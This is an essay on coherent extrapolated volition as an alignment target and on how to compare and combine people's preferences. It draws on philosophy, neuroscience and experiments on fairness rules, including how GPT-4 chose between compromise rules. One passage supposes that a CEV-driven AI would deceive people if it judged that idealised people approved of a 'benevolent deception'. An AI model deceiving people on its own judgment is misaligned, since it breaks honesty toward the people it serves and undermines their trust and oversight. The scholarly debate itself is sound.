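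The argument's premises are that builders can be badly wrong without knowing it, that good advice for them must be advice they would also give to their opponents, and that the advice that meets this test is to extrapolate everyone and count them equally. The first two are plausible, but other advice might also meet the test. A commenter on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article by Yudkowsky, asks what a new dictator of the world should do to be fair. The dictator could share all resources equally or leave everyone with what they have, and people could reasonably object to either. The commenter adds that equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, so offering them seems a poor way to persuade these people not to fight over the machine.

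Yudkowsky replies in the article that people can easily settle on "everyone alive today" without negotiating. He would leave out animals and the dead at the start, because living people can choose to include them later and because neither group can withdraw political support. Young children and tribes who have never heard of AI can't withdraw support either, but he includes them, partly because ignoring powerless living people seems more unfair than ignoring the dead. These judgments are reasonable, but the designer is the one making them. CEV leaves the rule for combining preferences open to revision, but the programmers decide whose preferences count in the first revision.

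Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He writes that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision, that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different final ones, and that the programmers' choices will have huge effects whether they like it or not. He claims only that they can try not to use this influence for their own ends.

### What a list of principles leaves out

Yudkowsky also argues against giving the AI a short list of moral principles. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so he pictures human values as a long sum, $U_1 + U_2 + \dots + U_{245}$. Someone who writes down ten principles captures at best a rough version of the first ten terms. A powerful machine that pursued only those ten would disregard the other 235, and might protect people from harm by taking away their freedom. He made the point again in 2008, writing in *What I Think, If Not Why* that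 programmers should not give an AI "a bag of things" they happen to favour, such as libertarianism or socialism.

Muehlhauser and Helm give further examples. A machine that maximised pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds repeating one blissful experience. The easiest way for a machine to maximise the satisfaction of desires might be to rewire people to want only to lie on the ground.

Bill Hibbard, an early critic, objected to such examples in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), arguing that a superintelligence could surely tell a happy person from a picture of a smile. He proposed using a formula to combine everyone's happiness, with unhappiness counting for more. A machine following this formula would ignore anything else that people care about, even if it recognised happiness perfectly.

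The argument works well against a fixed list of values but has much less force against a fixed rule for combining preferences. If an AI applied the equal-range rule to fully extrapolated wishes, every drive from $U_1$ to $U_{245}$ would count. The formula would omit only people's views about how to settle their conflicts. To reject such a rule, Yudkowsky must also assume that designers are likely to be wrong about fairness between people, as well as about what people value. He believes this, and says that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

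*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes fixing a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules in advance, on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs them, and leaving the rest to pluralism. CEV does not guarantee this minimum. If the AI concluded that idealised people would approve of a benevolent deception, it would deceive. Whether that is a fault depends on whether we trust our present view of honesty more than the view we would reach after long reflection, assuming the AI predicted that view correctly.

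### Starting with everyone or with each person

The AI could also give each person their own wish within their own part of the world, and let anyone who wanted collective decisions take part in them. Yudkowsky thinks this might be a good final arrangement, but that it would be a mistake to begin with it. His reasoning is as follows:

1. Nobody yet knows whether a collective or an individual arrangement is better.
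2. A procedure that makes one decision for everybody can decide to hand control to individuals.
3. A procedure that gives each individual separate control can't return to collective decisions, because nobody in it has the power to change the rules for everyone.
4. When we are unsure, we should start in a way that keeps the other option open.

He concludes that the AI should start collectively, and says he would recommend the opposite if the one-way step ran in the other direction.

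The definition of an individual would be among the rules that nobody could change. Yudkowsky gives the example of a six-month-old baby, whose parents expect it to grow into an ordinary human being but whose own mind contains no such plan. If the AI extrapolated the baby's mind alone, it might turn the baby into a strange kind of super-infant. A collective procedure could take the parents' wishes into account and could later decide to include chimpanzees, whereas an individual procedure would have to get all such questions right on the first attempt.

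In the questions at the end of the paper, Christian Rovner tells Yudkowsky he is uncomfortable that a majority could coerce a minority. He wants people to have power over themselves but not over others, and says that libertarianism imposes nothing on anyone. Yudkowsky replies that writing libertarianism into the first procedure would impose it on humanity. He concedes that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion, even given the one-way argument, but says he doesn't know whether libertarianism is correct.

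This concession limits the argument to people who share his uncertainty. A convinced libertarian would think it wrong to let a majority vote on whether people may run their own lives, even if the majority votes to let them. The libertarian would still object if the mistake could be corrected later.

The third step is also only partly true. If Ruth, Sam and Tom start with the right to travel separately, they can still agree to go together. Ruth and Sam just can't force Tom to come, and a libertarian would say the arrangement is meant to prevent that. If the friends start with majority voting instead, two of them can vote to let everybody travel separately, but they can also vote to take away Tom's vote for good. A collective start can therefore lead to a step that nobody can undo. Yudkowsky guesses that extrapolated humanity would adopt a bill of rights, and might make it binding on every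 later system, even if people changed their minds.

So reversibility doesn't clearly favour a collective start. The collective procedure's remaining advantage, if the extrapolation works and the majority is decent, is that people who have thought for much longer would choose which options to rule out. Under an individual procedure, the programmers would rule out some of them in advance. Yudkowsky's protection against failure is an off switch, possibly controlled by a single person who inspects the outcome first.

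In a 2005 exchange on the same mailing list, Russell Wallace suggested a compromise between the two, in which humanity would start collectively but people would have the right to opt out. He added that even if a hundred preconditions would be too many, the right number need not be zero. In *Re: Extrapolated volition* (2005), Michael Wilson agreed about the number, and replied that in theory the collective procedure would create a right to opt out if that was a good idea. But he doubted that this would happen reliably in practice, because the result would depend on the starting structure much more than Yudkowsky might like. If so, leaving out a right to opt out would also affect the outcome. Wilson still preferred adjusting the structure to make some conclusions easier to reach over writing rules directly.

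### The later version and its timing

Yudkowsky and other editors last revised the Arbital article in August 2023, according to the copy on LessWrong. In this version, a superintelligence would do what people alive now would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and consider all the arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better. It would act only to the extent that most of them would predictably want the same things. The list of improvements no longer includes growing up together.

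The article also clarifies what the AI should leave alone. Nearly everyone might want protection from a machine that would turn them into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the machine and let people choose their own toppings. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the word "coherent" doesn't mean people's volitions will agree, only that the AI should act on the parts that do. The same page notes that people now often use CEV for what one idealised person would want, which leaves out the problem of combining preferences.

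Arbital presents CEV as a proposal that people who disagree could accept in advance. Suppose two scientists have very different beliefs about the mass of the electron. Neither would want an AI programmed with the other's figure or with the midpoint. But both might accept an AI that weighs the evidence by standard rules, since each expects the result to prove them right. The comparison is weaker for moral disputes. The electron has a mass whatever anyone thinks, but Yudkowsky considers it unlikely that everyone is asking the same underlying moral question, so two people might expect to disagree even after extrapolation. He argues that before anyone knows the results, neither person could give others a good reason why the AI should extrapolate only his or her volition.

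The biggest change of emphasis is that Yudkowsky now says CEV is unsuitable for anybody's first superintelligent AI. An AI carrying out CEV would act independently on a task with no end point, which makes it harder to build safely than one with a limited job. Its instructions refer back to themselves, and phrases such as "know more" are hard to define without making value judgments. The AI might have to learn to do what its programmers mean before they instruct it to carry out CEV.

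He recommends starting with a "Task AGI", an AI that carries out a limited task to remove the immediate danger from other advanced AI. CEV could then be the goal of a second system, which the people involved had agreed on beforehand. He thought this order was wiser if human-level AI was twenty years away or less. In a 2023 note, he wrote that people of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement CEV at all, however long they had to think about it.

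Other researchers have turned to nearer-term problems. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes CEV as a precursor of its programme for AI that helps people flourish, but it doesn't assume that human flourishing has a coherent end point. It also replaces the single superintelligence with many organisations and systems pursuing different goals, none of which could carry out humanity's decision.

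## Whether shared human psychology can supply the common scale

CEV would start with a detailed model of every person's mind. If those minds already contained a standard for comparing Ruth's gain with Tom's loss, the AI could use it, and nobody would have to choose a scale. People do seem to have something like this standard. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. He grants that we often get such comparisons wrong, but argues that this doesn't make them meaningless.

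### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi's method asks people to compare whole positions, such as being Ruth in Bangkok and being Tom in Cardiff. Being Tom includes having Tom's tastes, so Ruth should not ask how much she would enjoy Tom's holiday herself. Philosophers call these preferences *extended*, or sometimes *empathetic*. Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains how to get a common scale from them. Applied to the three friends, the steps are:

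1. Ruth imagines every combination of friend and city as fully as she can, and ranks them all.
2. She gives the worst combination 0 and the best 1.
3. She places the others between 0 and 1 by comparing them with gambles, as she did when she valued the three cities for herself.
4. She checks that her numbers for being Tom match Tom's own preferences between cities and between gambles, and does the same for Sam.

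Suppose Ruth and Sam both do this.

| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Ruth, as Ruth sees it | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Being Sam, as Ruth sees it | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Being Tom, as Ruth sees it | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Ruth's totals** | 1.3 | 1.3 | **1.5** |
| Being Ruth, as Sam sees it | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Being Sam, as Sam sees it | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Being Tom, as Sam sees it | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
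| **Sam's totals** | 1.5 | **1.9** | 1.2 |

Both sets of numbers pass the check in step 4. But Ruth thinks Sam has little at stake, and her totals favour Cardiff, while Sam thinks he has more at stake than anyone, and his totals favour Bangkok. The check cannot show who is right because it only tests comparisons within one person's life.

Harsanyi would say that at least one of them has made a mistake about psychology. He writes the utility of person *i* as

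$$U_i(A_i) = V(A_i, R_i),$$

where $A_i$ is the person's circumstances and $R_i$ is a list of the psychological characteristics that genes, education and experience have given them. *V* stands for the psychological laws that turn the two into a level of utility. Since $R_i$ includes everything that makes one person's utility function differ from another's, *V* is the same for everybody. Harsanyi also used what he called the similarity postulate, that people's basic psychological reactions are much alike once we allow for differences in things like taste and education. On this view, Ruth and Sam have different estimates of a single function, and better information should bring them closer together. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, had already argued that the weights could be more or less objective, depending on how much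 we know about the individuals.

The difficulty is that people's choices do not determine *V*, however many of them we observe. Take any positive factor $a(R)$ that depends only on a person's characteristics. The function

$$V'(A, R) = a(R)\,V(A, R)$$

predicts exactly the same choices as *V*, but it could make excitable people count ten times as much as calm ones. The similarity postulate rules this out by assuming that people with different characteristics still feel things about equally strongly. That is a reasonable default for creatures with similar bodies and brains, but the choices themselves don't support it over the alternatives.

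Other evidence helps a little. Pettigrew argues that the strength of a desire is a real feature of the mind, which also affects how much a person hopes for something and how disappointed they are if they don't get it. He quotes Harsanyi's apparently autobiographical example of a man who risks his life to escape a despotic government that has barred him from university. The risk shows how much the man wants an education compared with staying alive, but other people may value staying alive more or less than he does.

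Harsanyi expected the method to produce large errors about people from very different cultures. He also doubted that he could ever tell whether admirers of some obscure form of abstract art really enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves, but he thought few moral or political decisions depend on cases like that.

In *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* (2014), the legal scholar Matthew Adler argues that an observer cannot fully imagine being some other people, because they have characteristics she could not acquire without ceasing to be herself. He suggests replacing empathy with sympathy, an attitude of care and concern for the other person, but he expects sympathetic observers to disagree.

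### Comparison by simulation

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that people compare different people's utilities by simulating their minds. To simulate Tom, Ruth pretends to have his beliefs and desires, lets her own mind react to them, and attributes the reaction to Tom. *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered* (2014) separates the claim in Goldman's 1995 paper that ordinary people compare utilities this way from the claim that the method is reliable.

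Someone who simulates another person's mind can predict that person's choices and still misjudge their utility. If Tom reacts twice as strongly as Ruth to everything, her simulation will give him half the utility he really has. She could still predict all his choices, so she would never discover the error. Simulation is therefore a reliable way to compare utilities only if the similarity postulate is roughly true, and its success at predicting behaviour is no evidence for the postulate.

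People may even have trouble simulating themselves. Pettigrew wonders whether he could judge if losing his job now would be worse than having a child who loses their job years later. Someone who has never had children may not know how they would feel as a parent. Simulation should work better for experiences that both people have had, such as hunger or a broken arm.

### When people's extended preferences differ

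If Ruth and Sam still disagree when both are rational and well informed, the group needs a rule for combining their comparisons, which is its original problem again. Greaves and Lederman (2016) study this second round of aggregation in *Aggregating extended preferences*.

A cautious rule would accept a comparison only if everyone agrees with it. But if a single rational, informed person thinks education is bad for people, this rule can never count a life with more education as better than an otherwise identical life with less. In a country of any size, somebody will probably dispute almost any comparison between two positions. Under the rule, we then couldn't say that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, which Greaves and Lederman treat as obvious.

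They call a rule *spineless* if every individual has this kind of veto, so that the rule never ranks one position above another when anyone has the opposite preference. They prove that a rule must be spineless if it meets the following conditions:

- It respects unanimous strict preferences.
- Its strict rankings are transitive.
- It treats individuals alike. Annie's opinion about being Annie can carry extra weight, as long as Ben's opinion about being Ben gets the same privilege.
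- It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- It can handle a wide enough variety of extended preferences.

Unlike Arrow's theorem, this result doesn't require the rule to rank every pair. Using people's preferences over gambles doesn't help either if independence still holds, because each person's extended utilities have their own arbitrary scale.

It is also not enough to consider only the extended preferences that people actually have. If preferences determine who is better off, they must also determine who would have been better off if people had wanted different things. Together, these comparisons form a rule that covers all the cases, and the theorem applies to that rule.

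Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, reaches a similar result about ideal advisors, imaginary people whose informed and impartial preferences are supposed to determine what is morally better. If the advisors could have any combination of rankings, only a rule of unanimity would satisfy conditions much like Arrow's. An AI that asked idealised people to compare one another's gains would have the same difficulty unless their answers converged.

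Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives. The main argument for this condition is that it discourages dishonest voting, which is not a concern here because nobody is voting and the aim is to establish who is better off. But they advise against using Borda's points. Anyone willing to measure well-being by an option's place in a ranking could use people's ordinary rankings, without asking what it is like to be someone else.

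They think the Kemeny–Young rule, which chooses the ranking that reverses as few of the individual judgments as possible, is a more promising starting point. Suppose seven acquaintances of the three friends consider each friend in his or her least favourite city, and rank these three situations from best to worst.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three acquaintances | Ruth in Amsterdam | Tom in Bangkok | Sam in Cardiff |
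| Two acquaintances | Tom in Bangkok | Sam in Cardiff | Ruth in Amsterdam |
| Two acquaintances | Sam in Cardiff | Ruth in Amsterdam | Tom in Bangkok |

Unanimity gives no answer about any pair, and majority voting produces a cycle. The ranking in the first row reverses eight individual judgments, two for each of the four people who disagree with it. Every other ranking reverses at least ten, so the rule selects the first row and ranks Sam in Cardiff as worst off. The rule violates independence because Sam's position would rank above Ruth's, by four votes to three, if nobody had been asked about Tom.

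This rule uses only rankings, so it cannot compare the sizes of people's gains. Greaves and Lederman suggest looking for a version that uses utilities, but they don't offer one, and they believe extended preferences fail for other reasons. Even if someone finds one, a designer would have to choose it over its rivals, much as designers already have to choose between equal range and equal variance.

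### A sense of fairness that evolved

*The homeless observer* (Fontaine, 2010) describes how, between the 1950s and the mid-1960s, Harsanyi's interest shifted from empathetic understanding to game theory, and from what an observer does not know about people to what people do not know about each other. The game theorist Ken Binmore combines the two approaches. In his account, people have empathetic preferences because comparing themselves with others helped their ancestors cooperate.

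Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, starts from the fact that people who deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate in many stable ways and need some means of settling on one. He thinks fairness evolved for this purpose, probably beginning with the sharing of food within families. In his model, Adam and Eve consider a division fair when

$$\frac{g_A}{w_A} = \frac{g_E}{w_E},$$

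where $g_A$ and $g_E$ are their gains from cooperating and $w_A$ and $w_E$ measure how much each of them is worth in the eyes of their society. The ratio of these two worths is the standard of comparison between them. Within a family, Binmore guesses, people inherit a tendency to base it on kinship. A full cousin, who has a one in eight chance of sharing any particular gene, would count for an eighth as much as oneself. Among strangers, culture sets the ratio.

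Binmore's evidence for a shared human sense of fairness is that hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari, Greenland, Australia and Brazil all shared food, especially meat, very equally and tolerated no bosses. He compares fairness to language, which in his view has a common deep structure even though different societies speak different languages. Similarly, all societies would use the formula above, but with different values for $w_A$ and $w_E$.

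Binmore also predicts that a society will adjust its view of what people are worth over time, until the fair division is the same as the one they would reach by hard bargaining. Suppose Adam and Eve each value every portion of meat equally, and hard bargaining would give Adam six portions and Eve three. Their society will eventually regard Eve as worth half as much as Adam and call the division fair. Binmore's own example is the poor relative at an eighteenth-century dinner table, who would be in trouble for taking a generous helping.

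This prediction is more speculative than the evidence about hunter-gatherers. But if it is even partly right, an AI that took its scale from the comparisons people make today would also adopt the inequalities of power that shaped those comparisons. People who understood where their standard came from might reject it. They would then need another way to decide what Eve's gain is worth, which the evolved formula does not provide.

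### Measuring value in nerve impulses

Another possibility is to measure the strength of people's preferences directly in the brain. In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, writing on LessWrong as lukeprog, imagined an AI that had extrapolated everyone's values and found that they still differed. He wanted the AI's objective to meet conditions like Arrow's, including independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is impossible if preferences are only rankings. But he argued that neuroscientists had found that the brain encodes preferences cardinally and in a natural unit, the number of times a nerve cell fires per second.

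Cardinal preferences alone would not avoid Arrow's impossibility result, which still holds when each person's utilities have a separate scale. Muehlhauser's argument therefore depends on measuring everyone's preferences in the same unit, with an impulse in Ruth's brain treated as equivalent to one in Sam's.

Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, replied that economists already use cardinal utilities and that the open problem is how to combine different people's utilities. A person's brain might represent their preferences with one set of numbers out of the infinitely many that would produce the same choices. Wei Dai thought it "morally indefensible" to weight people by whichever set their brain happened to use. Muehlhauser answered that he did not know how to solve this, and that his post was only about Arrow's theorem.

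Another commenter pointed out that people might not leave their scales alone. Someone who could modify their own brain might replace their utility function with

$$u_{\text{new}} = 100 \times u_{\text{old}}.$$

Their own decisions would stay the same, but they would have a hundred times as much influence on the group's decisions. Anyone with the right technology could therefore become a utility monster. An AI could refuse to count changes made for this purpose, but it would need a standard for how strongly a person ought to feel, which the firing rates could not provide.

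The neuroscience was not settled, but Wei Dai's objection would hold even if it were. Kaj Sotala, a researcher who also commented on the post, suspected that the claims about the brain were dangerous oversimplifications and urged Muehlhauser to submit them to a peer-reviewed journal. The blogger Scott Alexander worried that the signals measure what people want, whereas CEV should use what they approve of.

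In a later post, *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, Muehlhauser described a theory in which three systems in the brain value options separately and can disagree. The first works out the likely consequences of each action. The second repeats whatever was rewarded before, so an animal that has learned to press a lever for cheese will keep pressing it after someone poisons the cheese. The third produces automatic approach and avoidance, and drives an animal towards food even in an experiment where approaching makes the food retreat. Muehlhauser was inclined to keep only the system that considers consequences. Yudkowsky was suspicious of such a convenient answer, and joked that love and friendship might turn out to be in the other two. Choosing between the systems means deciding which of a person's wishes matter, and recording more nerve cells would not settle that question.

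The unit also seems to change with the situation. In 2009 the neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa reported that cells that encode value in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, adapt to the range of rewards on offer. The wider the range, the less a given increase in value changes their firing rate.

Suppose, in the extreme case, that a cell in Ruth's brain always fires 10 times a second for the worst option she is considering and 50 times for the best. With all three cities available, Amsterdam gets 10 impulses, Bangkok 40 and Cardiff 50. If the airline cancels its flights to Amsterdam, Bangkok drops to 10 and Cardiff stays at 50. The gap between Bangkok and Cardiff grows from 10 impulses to 40, although Ruth feels the same about both cities. The cell's firing rate follows the equal-range rule for whatever options she is considering, so adding up such signals would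 violate the independence condition that Muehlhauser wanted to satisfy. An AI could correct for the adaptation only if it had some other measure of how much the options matter to her.

Researchers in Japan are trying to develop a better measure by using brain activity to compare people's happiness, in a project that the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) selected in 2021 and describes in *Maximizing well-being and agency*. In JST's *ヒト脳指標による喜びと志の個人間比較技術開発* (2023), the team cites Arrow's theorem as a reason for the work and plans to combine several physiological measures because behaviour alone cannot provide the comparisons. JST's *Comprehensive understanding of utility representation in primate brain for interindividual comparison* (2023) reports that nerve cells in several reward areas encode subjective value, so there may be no single signal to read. JST's *Progress Report* still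 treats measuring and aggregating people's happiness as something the project has yet to achieve. Even a reliable indicator would not settle Wei Dai's question of whether people whose brains react more strongly should get more of what they want.

### What rough comparisons can settle

Putting two people on one scale takes less information than a full model of both minds. Pettigrew shows that two matching points, at which both people are equally well off, are enough. Adding their utilities requires only one matching difference, a change that matters equally to both people.

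The gap between the best and worst things a person can imagine makes a poor common scale. Pettigrew describes a man called Hieronymous who keeps imagining worse tortures. If his worst imaginable outcome always gets 0 and his best always gets 1, each worse torture he imagines raises his utility for a lemon ice cream, though he likes ice cream no more than before.

Ordinary experiences that people share are a better choice. Suppose Ruth and Tom both have a severe toothache, and we assume that a day's relief would be worth the same to each of them. If their choices between gambles show that relief is worth 0.2 on Ruth's scale and 0.1 on Tom's, we should multiply Tom's utilities by 2. If we are confident only that relief is worth between 0.75 and 1.5 times as much to Tom as to Ruth, the right factor is between 1.5 and 3.

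For the friends' holiday, that is accurate enough. If Ruth and Sam keep their original numbers, which we assume are on the same scale, and we multiply Tom's by *t*, the totals are

$$\text{Amsterdam: } 0.5 + t, \qquad \text{Bangkok: } 1.75, \qquad \text{Cardiff: } 1 + 0.5t.$$

Amsterdam wins whenever *t* is above 1.25, so it wins throughout the range. If the evidence had only put *t* between 1 and 2, the friends would not know whether to go to Amsterdam or Bangkok.

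The same kind of evidence can show that the neighbour who claimed to care a hundred times as much as anyone else about the vacant plot was exaggerating. The neighbour's choices would show how much the orchard matters to them compared with relief from toothache, and one person's toothache is very unlikely to be a hundred times as bad as another's.

But the original dispute, with ten neighbours for the orchard and eleven for the playground, is too close for this method. With everyone on an equal range, the orchard wins if each of the ten has more than 1.1 times as much at stake as each of the eleven, and otherwise the playground wins or ties. A judgment about toothache could be wrong by half, so it is too imprecise to establish a difference of a tenth.

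## How people in fact combine the interests of a group

Even with a reliable common scale, an AI would still need a rule for combining the numbers. It could add them, multiply them or look only at the worst-off person. One way to derive the rule from human minds is to find out which one people already follow when they judge what would be best for a group.

### The sum against the product

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked Americans to advise an imaginary health department. Each question described three groups of equal size and three proposals, and asked which proposal was the "best compromise". Depending on the question, the proposals would make medical visits cheaper, shorten waits or journeys, or add years of life. In one case, the two main contenders reduced the cost of a visit by these amounts in dollars:

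| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven plan | 1 | 101 | 101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Even plan | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | **132,651** |

The third proposal scored lower than both under either rule. Adding the benefits favours the uneven plan because two groups each get 50 dollars more than under the even plan and only one gets 50 dollars less. Multiplying the benefits favours the even plan because the uneven one divides the first group's benefit by 51 and doesn't quite double the other two.

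The researchers used 18 cases in which the sum and the product favour different proposals, and collected 216 answers in each of four conditions. When people saw only the numbers, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. When they also saw charts, 67% to 76% of answers matched the product. One chart showed each proposal as a set of bars whose total area was the sum, and another showed it as a box whose volume was the product. Most people favoured the product even when the only chart they saw displayed the sum, so the charts probably didn't create the preference.

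The charts helped people understand the task. When both rules favoured the same proposal, people without charts chose it only 42% of the time, not much more often than chance. Only a fifth of the 3,239 people who took the qualifying test passed it, so the participants were also unusually good at reading charts.

The researchers put the same questions to language models. In every condition, GPT-4 chose the option selected by the product rule in at least 60 of 72 answers and never chose the one selected by the sum rule. A one-page companion paper, Moore, Levine and Choi's *Perceptions of Compromise* (2024), also reports that people and capable models both prefer the product rule. But when both rules selected the same option, GPT-4 chose it in only 16 to 26 of 40 answers, so it was not simply following the product rule. It could do the multiplication when asked. These models date from 2023 and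 2024, and newer ones may answer differently.

The two rules often give the same answer. Moore and colleagues found that they gave different answers in fewer than 1% of possible cases when every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. The answers differed in 17% of cases with random benefits from 1 to 101, and in about 15% of the moral dilemmas in an existing dataset.

### What else could explain the answers

A person could choose the even plan without multiplying the benefits, because it is also the best plan for the worst-off group and has the highest total benefit among plans that give every group at least 20 dollars. Moore and colleagues tested two alternatives to the product: helping the worst-off group first, and adding the benefits but subtracting a penalty for inequality. When these rules and the product led to different plans, participants preferred the plan with the highest product. But at two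 moderate settings of the penalty, the penalised sum always led to the same plan as the product, so the answers cannot be used to distinguish the two rules.

As in the neighbours' dispute, which plan has the highest product depends on the starting point. If each group's costs would rise by 100 dollars without a deal, every benefit would be 100 dollars larger and the uneven plan would have the higher product, about 4.1 million compared with 3.4 million. The experiment counted every benefit from zero, so it doesn't show whether people's choices would also change with the starting point.

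A different task gave more support to helping the worst-off person. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked Americans to imagine managing a hotel and choosing one drink to serve to two guests, who had said how much they would enjoy each option. One of the 20 choices looked like this:

| | Drink 1 | Drink 2 | Drink 3 | Drink 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
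| Enjoyment of the two guests | 3 and 4 | 5 and 8 | 4 and 11 | 2 and 12 |
| Sum | 7 | 13 | **15** | 14 |
| Product | 12 | 40 | **44** | 24 |
| Less happy guest | 3 | **5** | 4 | 2 |

The worst-off-first rule best described people's choices over all 20 questions, out of four rules the researchers compared. The other three were the sum, a preference for equality and a preference for making one guest as happy as possible. The result held whether the manager was a person or a robot, and whether the guests were friends or strangers. However, each version had only about 35 participants, and the researchers did not test the product rule. The evidence is also mixed, since Moore and colleagues cite work by Bruner in which people preferred the largest total to helping the worst-off person.

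People also seem reluctant to concentrate harm on one person. Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, had 68 people decide who would undergo a painful cold-water test. They could give a long spell to one person or a shorter spell to each of three or four others, for example 60 seconds for one or 30 seconds each for four. Participants spared the single person in 59% of choices, even though this usually meant more pain in total. They did so more often when doing nothing would spare that person. The researchers found that people differed in how much weight they gave to the worst-off person and in how much pain they thought acceptable for one person to bear.

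A simpler explanation for the answers about the health department may be that people add up each person's *utility*. Ranking by the product is the same as ranking by the sum of the logarithms, which rise more and more slowly as the numbers grow. If people think that the first dollar someone saves matters more than the hundredth, they could choose the even plan because they believe it produces the larger total utility.

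Greene and Baron (2001), in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, found the same pattern when the numbers already stood for utility, where that explanation should not apply. Their participants judged distributions of money and life expectancy, rated how good each outcome was for an individual, and then judged distributions described by such ratings. They discounted high ratings much as they had discounted large amounts of money, although the ratings already reflected the declining value of money.

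This may be because people believe that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, which is a moral view that a derived rule should respect. Or they may be treating the ratings as if they were money, and so applying the same discount twice. An AI that extrapolated their views would correct this mistake, and some of them might then favour the sum.

### Choosing without knowing one's own place

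People who know how each rule would affect them may choose the one that benefits them. To prevent this, the philosopher John Rawls proposed the *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will have in it. Rawls thought they would choose principles that make the worst-off as well off as possible. Harsanyi, who had used a similar idea earlier, thought they would choose to maximise average utility.

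Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tested both predictions with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. Each group discussed four principles for distributing income:

- make the lowest income as high as possible;
- make the average income as high as possible;
- make the average as high as possible, provided nobody falls below a set floor;
- make the average as high as possible, provided the gap between the highest and lowest incomes stays within a set limit.

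In most sessions the group had to agree unanimously on a principle. The researchers then picked a set of incomes that fitted the chosen principle and paid each student according to an income drawn at random from that set. In some sessions the students instead earned their incomes through a task, and they didn't know what it would be when they chose the principle.

Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, about 78% chose to maximise average income with an income floor. Ten chose to maximise the average without conditions, and only one chose to maximise the lowest income. In the discussions, many students wanted to make sure nobody went hungry but worried that a high floor would give people less reason to work. Wolf and Lenger (2013), in *Choosing Inequality*, also found that people accept stark inequality if there is a strong income floor.

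This result counts against Rawls's prediction more clearly than against Harsanyi's. Harsanyi's prediction was about average utility, while the students chose rules for income. If money matters most to people who have very little, a group that wanted the highest average utility might well guarantee a minimum income.

The principle is also incomplete until someone sets the floor. The North American groups that chose a floor set it at about 10,000 to 11,000 dollars a year on average, and the Polish groups set it at nearly 20,000. In the health department's case, the principle selects the even plan if the floor is 20 dollars and the uneven plan if it is 1 dollar.

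Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, used the veil to study how people choose principles for an AI assistant. In five online studies with 2,508 people in Britain, each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields, some with far more trees than others. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should collect trees for the players with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping the players with the richest ones. Some chose before they knew which field they would get, and others chose afterwards.

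In the second study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. Three other studies found effects in the same direction. The fifth study found no significant effect. Its participants still saw charts of the outcomes, but the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions of the principles. People's choices may therefore depend on whether they see the principles described in words.

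The researchers then gave each participant a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. Some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a rich field, so keeping to their choice would cost them money. Of these people, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their choice in the second study, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and would now lose money by keeping to that choice, about 30% kept to it in both conditions. This is some evidence that people keep to a choice to help the worst-off when their perspective changes, though the second choice was hypothetical.

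Most participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, while only one of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups did. Much of the difference may come from the options people were given, since leaving out a principle can change which one they prefer. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, so nobody could choose a high total with a guaranteed minimum. They suggest testing mixed principles of this kind.

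Hiding people's positions from them can make them favour the worst-off less. In one version of the hotel experiment, Gates and colleagues told participants that they were one of the two guests but not which one. Their choices moved towards the sum. When the researchers fitted a single set of weights to everyone's choices, the worst-off-first rule got 52% of the weight and the sum got 48%. In the other four versions, the worst-off-first rule got all the weight.

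The two findings are compatible because the studies compared the veil with different situations. The British participants without a veil knew what they stood to gain, so the veil removed a reason to be selfish. The hotel managers had nothing to gain until they were told that they were one of the guests. That turned an impartial decision into a gamble on their own behalf, and someone making a gamble may reasonably choose the drink with the higher average. A designer who wants to know what impartial people would choose therefore has to decide whether to ask people with no stake in the outcome or people who imagine they could be any member of the group.

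### Differences between countries

The Polish students in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's study lived under a communist government and differed from the North Americans in many attitudes. Even so, under comparable conditions, 9 of 12 Polish groups and all 14 North American groups chose an average with a floor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also found that the students' backgrounds did not predict what their groups chose. But all the participants were university students, who may have more in common with one another than with the rest of their own societies.

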